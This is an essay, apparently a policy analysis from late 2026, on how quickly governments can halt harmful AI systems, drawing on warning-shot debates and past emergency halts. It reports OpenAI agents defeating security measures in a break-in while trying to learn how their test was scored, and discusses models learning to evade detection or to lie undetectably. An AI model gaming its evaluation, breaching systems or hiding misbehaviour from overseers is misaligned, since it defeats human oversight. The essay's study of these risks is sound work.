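We cannot infer from three famous scandals how often governments fail to stop harmful systems quickly. Suppose governments run 100 such systems and stop 90 within a few months, while the other ten run for years and lead to public inquiries. Somebody who reads only the inquiries will find ten failures out of ten, although the true failure rate is 10%.

Some governments do stop quickly. In August 2020, four days after A-level results came out, the British government abandoned an algorithm that had lowered many pupils' grades. Pupils across the country received their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. Nobody could dismiss their complaints as isolated, and universities were about to allocate places based on the grades.

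Inquiries can also make warnings look clearer than they were. The Horizon inquiry reviewed over 270,000 documents, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*. Investigators searching that many documents would probably find an objection even if the project had gone well. The Dutch legal advice of 2009 may look more like a warning now than it did then. Hindsight matters much less for Robodebt's early warnings, since officials had an explicit legal objection and a comparison showing that averaging nearly always gave a different result from a proper calculation.

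The missing cases may include failures as well as successes. Horizon became a scandal partly because Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster who led the group lawsuit, pursued it for some two decades. A system that harmed people who never found one another, or who believed the mistake was their own, might have run just as long without leading to an inquiry.

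## Whether public alarm leads to action

The victims of Robodebt and Horizon struggled for years to get the public's attention, but the Hugging Face break-in got it almost as soon as OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July 2026. The months since are therefore a useful test of an old argument about whether people would act on a warning shot.

People who count on warning shots are assuming that a visible failure will come before a catastrophic one, that people will agree on what it means, that they will respond to the right danger, and that governments will act in time. Someone who gives each of these four steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones succeed, should give the whole sequence about a 66% chance. At 70% for each step, that falls to 24%. Mild disagreements about each step can therefore lead people to opposite conclusions about the whole sequence.

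### A small failure before a large one

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects early failures and argues that weaker systems are easier to stop and worse at predicting when people will catch them. He thinks efforts to correct misbehaving systems "might well" avert a catastrophe, but are not guaranteed to. He also quotes a more hopeful researcher, Ben Garfinkel, who reasoned in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a problem long before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't keep building systems that fail in the same frightening way.

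If weak systems misbehave openly because they are bad at avoiding detection, stronger ones will give fewer warnings even if they are no safer. Developers could then conclude that they had fixed the problem. Carlsmith adds that the period of open misbehaviour could be very short, because a system that understands the benefits of gaining power may soon understand how to avoid getting caught.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are more pessimistic. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people a chance to stop it. Any disaster that serves as a warning would therefore come from a much weaker system.

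Events so far support the hopeful side on this point. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that early writers on AI safety often expected the world to go from apparently fine to lost quite quickly. Instead, OpenAI's agents misbehaved for two months, left tens of thousands of messages behind and injured nobody. This is good evidence about the systems of 2026, but much weaker evidence about later systems that might be better at hiding what they do.

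### Agreeing on what it means

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke, but only 10% did when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to appear calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

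A fire alarm solves this problem, although it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argues that AI will never provide such a signal because people will always be able to dispute what the warning signs mean. His essay is about recognising that human-level AI is near, but the argument applies to incidents too. The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Since nothing terrible happened, somebody else can call the same event a minor bug. Anthropic gave Congress a similar interpretation of its own incidents, blaming them on a misconfigured test.

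Some cases might be too clear to dismiss. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that catching an AI system in an obvious attempt to subvert security and escape would be an adequate warning, while milder versions probably wouldn't be. The July break-in was somewhere in between. The agents defeated security measures, but METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how their test was scored. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether this was a loss of control or an unusually determined attempt to cheat on the test.

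A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Governments could likewise decide in advance which events require a halt and rehearse the response. Even an arbitrary threshold might work if everyone knew about it beforehand.

Something like a fire alarm went off among AI researchers in September 2026. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that a researcher caused a panic by resigning from Anthropic with a warning that AI could "kill all humans", and that former colleagues quickly agreed. Several industry leaders also endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive for slower development. Once one insider had spoken, others apparently found it easier to do the same. But President Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", so the researchers and the government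 with the most power over them still did not agree.

### Responding to the right danger

People may also agree that something terrible happened but draw the wrong lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had used a jailbreak, they might say the model needed to be more intelligent to recognise the trick.

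Carlsmith worries about superficial repairs. If developers penalise a model whenever they catch it lying, they may teach it to tell only lies they can't detect. The warnings would then stop, but the model would be no more honest.

The political response to the break-in at least addressed the right kind of danger. Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked state agencies how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hacking like that in July. The federal AI Kill Switch Act also covers loss of control, but its exception for structured testing might exclude the incident its sponsors cited.

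Preparation affects which lesson people draw from an alarm. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, partly because some officials already wanted to. They think politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough of them had prepared. This is hopeful if the prepared plan is good, but the Iraq example also shows that people can use an alarm to carry out a plan that has little to do with its cause.

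### Lessons from the pandemic

Soares doubts that governments would act well even after a clear warning. In early 2021 he advised people concerned about AI to treat COVID-19 as a practice run by trying to get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more infectious or deadly in order to study them. Nobody knew whether such research had caused the pandemic, but the public was now paying attention to dangerous viruses. A ban would have put only a few researchers out of work, whereas a halt to AI development would threaten a huge industry. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he reported that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing".

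Commenters objected that COVID-19 is only one case. Governments acted forcefully after the September 2001 attacks, before the Year 2000 computer bug could cause trouble, and when the Soviet Union's collapse left nuclear weapons poorly secured. One commenter suggested that governments respond better when the harm is sudden, when it threatens decision-makers personally, and when they already have ways to respond. Another, who was familiar with policy campaigns, said activists normally expect major legislation to take six to ten years, so Soares may have given up too early. By 2025, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, the US government seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, though countries had barely coordinated. A change that takes five years is better than none, but it would come too late to help during an incident.

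Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, drew a similar lesson from the pandemic in 2020. Gradual progress in AI should give people time to learn from experience, notice warning signs and agree that there is a problem, but the pandemic had offered the same advantages and most institutions wasted them. Despite the experience of SARS, many countries did not stockpile protective equipment or expand testing in February 2020, and in March some articles still called the virus no worse than flu. Krakovna concluded that slow progress might not be much safer than fast progress unless institutions improved. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for the virus but could be fast enough for AI if the warnings come years ahead. Both may be right, since two months is quick for passing a law but far too slow for stopping a program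 that copies itself every day.

Even widespread awareness of the danger may not be enough if some developers carry on anyway. Carlsmith compares AI with climate change, which continues to get worse even though scientists first calculated it in 1896 and national leaders began discussing it in the late 1960s.

Much of this pessimism concerns very large tasks, such as banning a type of research worldwide or solving the alignment problem. Halting one system is a smaller task. Carlsmith acknowledges that some decisions, such as recalling a product, can be quick. The US government stopped two Anthropic models about a day after Amazon's warning, without any public campaign. Soares's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that one frightening incident would slow an entire industry, but a considerably weaker reason to doubt that officials would stop a single model that runs on one company's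 servers.

### Why some disasters change the law

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland describes "focusing events" as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's influence on policy depended heavily on whether an organised group was ready to use it. Scientists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for safer buildings. No comparable group did the same after hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

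The economist Anthony Downs explained why such groups have to hurry in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), which described an issue-attention cycle. An event alarms the public, and people are confident that somebody can solve the problem. Then they realise what a solution would cost, lose interest and turn to another issue. But agencies and programmes created while interest was high often survive. A law passed during the alarm may therefore last for decades, but if it narrowly fails to pass in time, its supporters may have to wait for the next disaster.

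The *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska was a focusing event that led to a law, but far too late to affect the spill itself. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade before the tanker ran aground in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, about 17 months later.

The July break-in fits Birkland's description well, and organised groups were ready for it. Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) lists four AI safety groups that backed the federal bill. Its sponsors probably started drafting it before OpenAI's disclosure, since two days is little time to write such a detailed bill. Similarly, Newsom's September 2026 order in California revived parts of a bill with a kill switch requirement that he had vetoed in 2024.

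Downs's theory gives less reason for optimism. He thought the public loses interest most easily when a problem hurts a minority and arises from arrangements that benefit many others. AI fits that description because it has hundreds of millions of users and the break-in had few direct victims. So far, new incidents have kept the subject in the news. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed more cases within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, and by November the Governor of California could refer to "dozens of recent incidents". Repeated incidents could sustain the alarm, or they could come to seem normal.

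### The first 137 days

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role in the break-in | 0 |
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 2 |
| 18 September | Newsom orders state agencies to draft recommendations | 59 |
| 3 November | Congressional elections and local votes on data centres | 105 |
| 18 November | California publishes its recommendations | 120 |
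| 1 December | Newsom plans an order to prepare for laws that have not passed | 133 |
| 5 December | Still no new US law that lets officials order an AI shutdown | 137 |

The quickest steps were those a few people could take by themselves. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and a governor can sign an executive order without asking the legislature. Many people must agree to make a law, and in Congress and California they had not yet done so.

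Newsom's order of 18 September asked state agencies only to explore whether the state could impose a kill switch, according to Deccan Chronicle's *California Governor Orders Exploration of AI 'Kill Switch'* (2026). The agencies had until 16 November to answer, so that lawmakers could take up their ideas in a special session. Newsom had less than six weeks left in office on 26 November, when Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported that he was "ready to go" but wanted legislative leaders to agree before he called the session.

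Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reported that Newsom next planned an order to help state agencies more quickly put into effect new AI rules, which the legislature had not yet passed. The order could shorten the delay between a law's passage and its first use, but it could not create the power to shut a model down. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

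California gained two binding laws at about this time. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that check AI systems for safety, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. Both bills dated from 2025, so the break-in didn't prompt them, although it may have made them easier to sign. In September, Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on both. Better auditing might reveal a dangerous system sooner, but neither law lets the state stop one.

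The political response to the AI alarm has had 137 days so far, and whether that is slow depends on the comparison. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people, while the Oil Pollution Act took almost four times as long as the AI response has had. It is therefore too early to conclude that the July alarm has failed politically. But it was never going to halt the system that caused it, because OpenAI had begun stopping its agents before the public knew they existed.

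### What the public was worried about

Americans were already uneasy about AI before the break-in. In 2021, the Pew Research Center found that 37% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. That share rose to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT became popular, and was 50% in 2025. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed down. Large majorities supported regulation a year before the summer of 2026, but their support had not led to a federal power to shut a model down.

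If a poll in the autumn of 2026 found that half of Americans were worried, it would only match the earlier level, though the figure would look dramatic by itself. To measure the effect of the break-in, a pollster would need to ask the same question shortly before and after 21 July, and even then other news could explain a change. It would also help to ask how much people cared, because someone can support AI regulation in a survey and then vote entirely on the price of food.

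The November elections are a better test of how much AI mattered to voters. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), noted that AI was newly prominent, with candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the industry did badly and those in favour of AI safety did well, but the national swing was so large that many of the winners would probably have won anyway.

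According to Transformer, the result still made strong AI legislation much more likely. Politicians respond to what they think voters will punish at the next election, even if it didn't decide the last one. Any bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

Voters' views were clearest on data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 local measures in ten states, most of them to restrict construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026) reported that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Loss of control over AI was not among the main complaints.

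This fits Mancur Olson's theory that small groups with a lot at stake organise most easily. The residents of a town next to a proposed data centre are such a group. They can see the site, estimate their electricity bills and meet at the town hall. A rogue AI system threatens far more people, who have no particular reason to know one another. Campaigners who want a law on dangerous AI may gain allies from the data centre protests, but those allies might be satisfied with cheaper electricity and a different site.

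### How citizens can reach one particular system

| Route | Likely speed | Can it stop one particular system? |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Up to about two years for Congress, plus time to pass a law | Only through the officials who win |
| Ballot measures | Months to two years or more | Rarely, because they usually set general rules |
| Lawsuits | Days for an emergency order, often years for a judgment | Yes, if the victim can identify the system and persuade a judge |
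| Protests and calls to officials | Days to months | Yes, if its owner or an official gives way |
| Refusing to use a product | Immediate for one user, months to affect revenue | Yes, if enough customers leave, but not an internal-only model |

How soon voters can respond depends on when the next vote is scheduled. The break-in became public 105 days before a national election. If OpenAI had disclosed it the day after the vote, voters would have waited just over two years for their next regular chance to replace members of Congress. Voters could act quickly on the data centre measures because local governments had already put them on the ballot, but such measures can't stop an existing model. A company denied one site can build elsewhere and keep its current computers running in the meantime. Over several years, many such refusals could slow the growth of computing power for all developers,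 including those that aren't dangerous.

Of these routes, only a lawsuit lets a private citizen obtain an order the company must obey. Judges can act within days when somebody shows a risk of immediate, irreparable harm, but Hugging Face didn't know whom to sue until 20 July, after OpenAI had begun stopping the agents. Proving a link between a chatbot and a suicide takes even longer. Character.AI announced its limit for minors 12 months after Megan Garcia sued, and no court had ordered it to.

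Protest can work quickly when it threatens a company's income. It took GPT-4o's users only a day to get OpenAI to promise to bring the model back. But they were asking for a product they would pay for, and a campaign to remove a profitable model would meet more resistance. Protesters can also press officials. AI Special Session, a grassroots campaign in California, asks people to make three phone calls, which it says take about five minutes, in support of a special session. The campaign also wants an immediate cap on the use of AI to automate AI research. The state's report proposes only a standby power to impose a cap, and says, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." Callers may find it easier to get officials to consider the state's plan than to change it.

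Individual customers have little influence when they leave. If nine million people stopped using ChatGPT, its weekly users would fall by about 1% from the number OpenAI reported in early 2026. Business customers have far more influence, since many of Anthropic's pay it over $1 million a year. A bank or hospital group could therefore achieve more than thousands of individual boycotters by making its contract conditional on a tested off switch. Neither group could have boycotted the research model that carried out most of the July attack, because it had no customers.

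## What makes some halts fast, and what they risk

Votes, boycotts and lawsuits usually take months to work, but governments have occasionally stopped large systems within hours. The table lists six quick halts, two of which stopped AI chatbots.

| Halt | Event to order | Order to stop | Order to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace, 11 September 2001 | 56 minutes | About 2½ hours | 2 days, then gradually |
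| US share trading, March 2020 | None, because a price fall triggers the halt | Immediate for shares, about a minute for futures | 15 minutes |
| Boeing 737 MAX 9, January 2024 | 1 day | Same day | 18 days |
| Cruise's driverless cars in California, October 2023 | 22 days | Same day | Never |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 10 days | 1 day | 29 days |
| Grok in Indonesia, January 2026 | About 2 weeks | Same day, but easy to evade | 22 days |

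### Clearing the sky in a morning

On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew one airliner into the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. and another at 9:03. A manager at the command centre of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, asked headquarters whether to stop all take-offs nationwide. The 9/11 Commission found that the command centre gave the order itself, at 9:25, while executives discussed it. At 9:42 its staff learned from television that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, the national operations manager, then ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport, an order nobody had given before.

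About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021) says the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m., although AIN (2007) cites field reports of landings as late as 2:07 p.m. Controllers had some preparation because a plan for clearing the skies in a military emergency had existed since 1971.

Another decision stalled that morning. At about 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighter jets to intercept United 93, which hijackers had also seized. The command centre replied that people well above them had to decide. When it raised the matter with headquarters 13 minutes later, an official answered, "Uh, ya know everybody just left the room." The aircraft crashed at 10:03, and headquarters never made the request. Sending fighters is a graver step than landing airliners, so it was reasonable to reserve the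 decision for senior people, but they then had to be reachable and ready to decide.

Landing every aircraft also spared officials from working out which ones were dangerous. They had received false reports that one crashed airliner was still flying and that hijackers had taken another, Delta 1989. A broad halt can make up for not knowing where the danger is, if the country can bear the disruption. The order to land came too late for the four hijacked aircraft, which were already in the air, and nobody knows whether it prevented other attacks. Flights resumed two days later, and FlightGlobal reported that airports reopened as they met new security requirements.

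### Fifteen-minute halts on the stock exchange

American stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the crash of 1987. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020 as COVID-19 spread. On 16 March, the index reached the 7% threshold at 9:30:01 a.m., one second after the market opened, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

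Nobody had to decide whether to halt trading, but people had prepared for it. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021) describes how, each time, exchange staff opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index had fallen 7%. Trading then stopped in more than 9,000 shares and funds. At the exchange for futures, which are contracts to trade later at an agreed price, staff halted trading manually about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps.

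It is less clear whether the halts did any good. The working group concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm, but its members were the exchanges and large trading firms, which were judging their own rule. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, though the halts helped stabilise the market overall. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts and told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the market would probably have been fine without them.

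A fixed trigger can cause the event it is meant to contain. In January 2016 China introduced a stock-market circuit breaker with a 5% threshold, which tripped on two of its first four days. On 7 January the market closed after 13 minutes, and the authorities suspended the rule that night (Caixin, *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days*, 2016). *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a model in which investors who fear being locked in sell faster as the threshold approaches. Similarly, people could rush to download an open-weight AI model if they expected regulators to withdraw it, and a developer close to a known limit might test less thoroughly to avoid finding that it had crossed the limit.

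### A missing panel and a missing piece of video

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The airline grounded its 65 aircraft of that type and, according to Flightradar24, cleared 18 of them the next day because they had recently had thorough inspections. The FAA grounded all 171 affected aircraft that same day, before it knew why the panel had come off. The legal test, quoted in Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Orders Grounding of Some MAX 9 Airplanes*, requires only that an unsafe condition "is likely to exist or develop" in other aircraft of the same design.

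The FAA had the same power after the first 737 MAX crash in 2018 but waited more than four months to use it, so the power to act alone doesn't guarantee speed. The fault in 2018 was in software, whereas everyone could see the hole in the aircraft in 2024. By then, the agency had also recently experienced the consequences of waiting.

Restarting was harder than the FAA expected. In *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), the agency first estimated that inspections would take four to eight hours per aircraft. Boeing then had to revise its instructions, and the FAA wanted data from 40 trial inspections before going further. It approved the process on 24 January and, in the same announcement, barred any increase in MAX production (FAA, 2024).

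California took longer to stop Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The next day, Cruise showed a video of the accident to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department said it had seen no footage of what happened after the initial stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect.

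Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. It later hired lawyers, who concluded that a poor internet connection may have interrupted the playback and that staff had not mentioned the dragging. Either way, officials did not see the most damaging evidence until half of the 22 days had passed. The halt was also permanent. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after it, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 without restoring the California service.

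### Two chatbots, and different countries' choices

Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a leak exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using people's data in training and no check on users' ages. The authority's president signed the order alone, as its rules allow in urgent cases. Such an order lapses unless the full board ratifies it within 30 days. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. On 11 April the authority published a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored access on 28 April after meeting enough of them.

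In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe. They found that the restriction cut the Italians' output by about half in the first two business days. Output then recovered. Use of tools for evading blocks also rose, which probably explains part of the recovery and means that the halt was incomplete.

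From late December 2025, users of the social network X had Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, alter photographs of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia on 11 January. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January.

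The law explains much of the difference. Indonesia's communications ministry can block a service itself, while Ofcom needs a court order. Blocking was faster but gave limited protection, because users elsewhere could still make images of Indonesians. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The restriction also applied in countries that had not blocked Grok. Nobody outside the company can say whether the blocks, the investigations or the bad publicity persuaded X to act. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after receiving assurances.

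### What the fast halts had in common

| Halt | Trigger fixed beforehand | One authority could act alone | Visible event | Tolerable cost of error | Easy restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace | No | Yes | Yes | For a few days | No |
| Share trading | Yes | No decision needed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MAX 9 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cruise | No | Yes | In part | For the public, not for Cruise | No |
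| ChatGPT in Italy | No | Yes | In part | Yes | After negotiation |
| Grok in Indonesia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | After negotiation |

Only the stock exchanges had a trigger fixed in advance, so a halt can be fast without one. In the other five cases, a single authority could act without permission. This is weak evidence, because these cases were chosen for their speed and slow halts may share the same feature. The FAA, for example, could also act alone but waited a long time in 2018 and 2019. Comparisons within a case are stronger evidence. On 11 September, the order that one manager could give took minutes, while the one that needed senior approval never came. In January 2026, a ministry that could block Grok did so before regulators that needed a court had opened an investigation.

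Of the things that make a halt fast, an easy restart seems to matter least. Officials grounded the MAX 9 and suspended Cruise without knowing how either would return. One cabinet secretary likewise issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models within about a day, with no agreement on how it would end. No visible event had prompted the order, which may be why people disputed it so fiercely.

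Most of these halts were also easy because the authorities knew what to stop and who ran it, and the operators obeyed. Neither would be true of a dangerous AI system running on unidentified machines, however quickly an official could act.

### Working out what a government would need

Governments could create some of these conditions for AI before an emergency. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments plan around what they must be able to do, because predictions about AI are unreliable. Britain's pandemic planning supports this concern. An influenza pandemic topped the country's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

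The method begins with a library of scenarios in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks, and cyberattacks. Within each group, the scenarios differ in their answers to three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, which gives up to eight combinations. Raters then ask whether each government capability, such as containing a model already in use, would help in each scenario, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

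In a small pilot, raters judged that 12 of 13 capabilities generally needed preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them, which would make partial preparation much less valuable than it looks. If each of 12 capabilities independently had a 95% chance of working, all 12 would work only 54% of the time.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their pilot's numbers are only illustrative. They covered 13 of 65 capabilities, rated each at most twice and did the rating themselves. Their ranking also depends on the goal. Coordination between institutions ranked near the top for most goals, but almost last when they counted only measures that would decisively stop the crisis. Containing a model in use then ranked first. The method also doesn't include triggers for action, so a government would still have to choose its own. The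 paper's easiest recommendation to carry out is to name a lead institution for each type of crisis now. That would help avoid the kind of confusion over who should decide that left the question of whether to send fighter jets unanswered in 2001.

### Ready-made agreements

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), proposes that governments draft international agreements before a crisis makes them politically possible. Its precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of climate-warming gases. American officials had a full draft years before other countries were ready to agree, so the final negotiations went faster. The AI drafts would come in modules that governments could combine to suit the crisis, along with "red lines" that would trigger agreed procedures if crossed.

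Kigali is good evidence that a draft can speed up a treaty, but weak evidence about emergencies, because those negotiations still took years. Chatham House's other cases are closer to emergencies. It credits the response to the 2008 financial crisis partly to institutions that already existed, and blames the poor coordination over COVID-19 partly on the World Health Organization's lack of enforcement power. With only three or four cases, we cannot separate the effect of preparation from other differences between them, such as how evenly the harm fell on powerful countries.

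Wilkinson and colleagues propose national emergency powers that activate automatically under conditions fixed in advance. Officials could then demand data quickly and temporarily restrict a system's operation. Choosing the conditions is difficult because AI has no equivalent of a stock index, a single public number that everyone accepts. "The model is dangerous" would be useless as a trigger because people would argue about it for weeks. An observable event, such as an agent gaining administrator access to another organisation's computers, would be much easier to use. But that trigger would miss dangers that begin in other ways, so officials would still need the power to act on their own judgement.

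### China's four phases

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the general emergency system China already has. The country's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. A national plan from February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September apply the four phases to generative AI and define four levels of severity, so officials and companies at least have a shared vocabulary for escalation.

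In early 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Regulators moved quickly to restrict it in government agencies and state-owned companies, and the national computer emergency team warned that it might delete emails and important data by mistake. The episode shows that Chinese officials can act fast on a modest danger, but it is limited evidence for the four-phase framework. Zhang and colleagues say only that the response resembled the framework, and almost any government can restrict software in its own offices.

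They consider the preparation phase underdeveloped, because existing rules deal mainly with content and ordinary security. They recommend that China require developers to publish dangerous-capability thresholds and the precautions each one triggers. Voluntary versions have a poor record. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and none has done so. In February 2026, Anthropic, which published the first policy of this kind, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Legislation would make a trigger considerably more reliable, because a company can remove one it set for itself just when it becomes inconvenient.

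### Rehearsals

The stock exchanges provide the best evidence that exercises can reveal problems before a crisis. They test their circuit breakers four times a year, and while preparing a test in 2019 they discovered that they had different plans for reopening after a full-day closure. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the month of the four halts, but didn't need it because the index never fell by 20% in a day, which would have triggered such a closure.

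Those tests check whether computers send and receive the right messages, which is simpler than checking whether ministers will make a hard decision. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, in Exercise Cygnus, then failed to act on many of its lessons, so an exercise also needs someone with the duty and money to fix the problems it reveals. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues recommended that the US government hold regular AI drills and set up a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that emergency response and cross-border exercises were still among the most evident gaps.

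### The case against fast powers

A government with the power to stop a dangerous model in an hour can also stop one that embarrasses it. In July 2025 a Turkish court restricted access to some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan. Critics also suspected a political grudge behind the order against Anthropic, and because the evidence was secret, that suspicion was hard to dispel. Even if officials never misuse the power, a company that fears it may avoid criticising them.

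Research on constitutions suggests a broader risk in emergency powers. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared these provisions with deaths in natural disasters, allowing for each disaster's severity. More people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency, and the effect was larger where declaring one was easier. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

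The finding is a correlation between countries, and something else about those countries could explain it. A state of emergency also lets a government rule by decree or limit protest, while an order to suspend one AI model gives it little power to use against opponents. The finding is therefore a strong reason not to handle AI incidents by declaring general emergencies. It is a weaker objection to a narrow power over products, like the FAA's, though a law that let officials shut down any AI system for any urgent reason would be much closer to the emergency powers Bjørnskov and Voigt studied.

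Mistakes are the more ordinary danger. A suspension can destroy a business before anyone has decided whether to let it resume, as happened to Cruise. False alarms can also lead to deaths later. In a 2009 study of American tornado warnings, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated that a typical increase (one standard deviation) in the share of an area's warnings that were false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%, presumably because people stopped taking shelter. The effect on halts might be smaller, because a company must obey a legal order whether or not it trusts the regulator. But officials who had wrongly switched off a popular product would probably hesitate the next time, and legislators might take away their power to order halts.

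### What safeguards cost in time

| Safeguard | Delay before the halt | What can go wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | None | A dangerous system restarts because the investigation is unfinished |
| Published reasons | None, if officials publish soon after the order | The explanation helps attackers |
| Review after the order | None | A safe system stays off until the review ends |
| Approval before the order | Hours or days | The harm grows in the meantime |

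Most safeguards can take effect after the system has stopped, so they don't delay the halt. Prior approval does, because the halt has to wait for a judge. If the harm doubles every day, a two-day wait multiplies it by four. For a product whose harm builds up over years, the same wait would hardly matter, so prior approval would protect against misuse while adding little harm.

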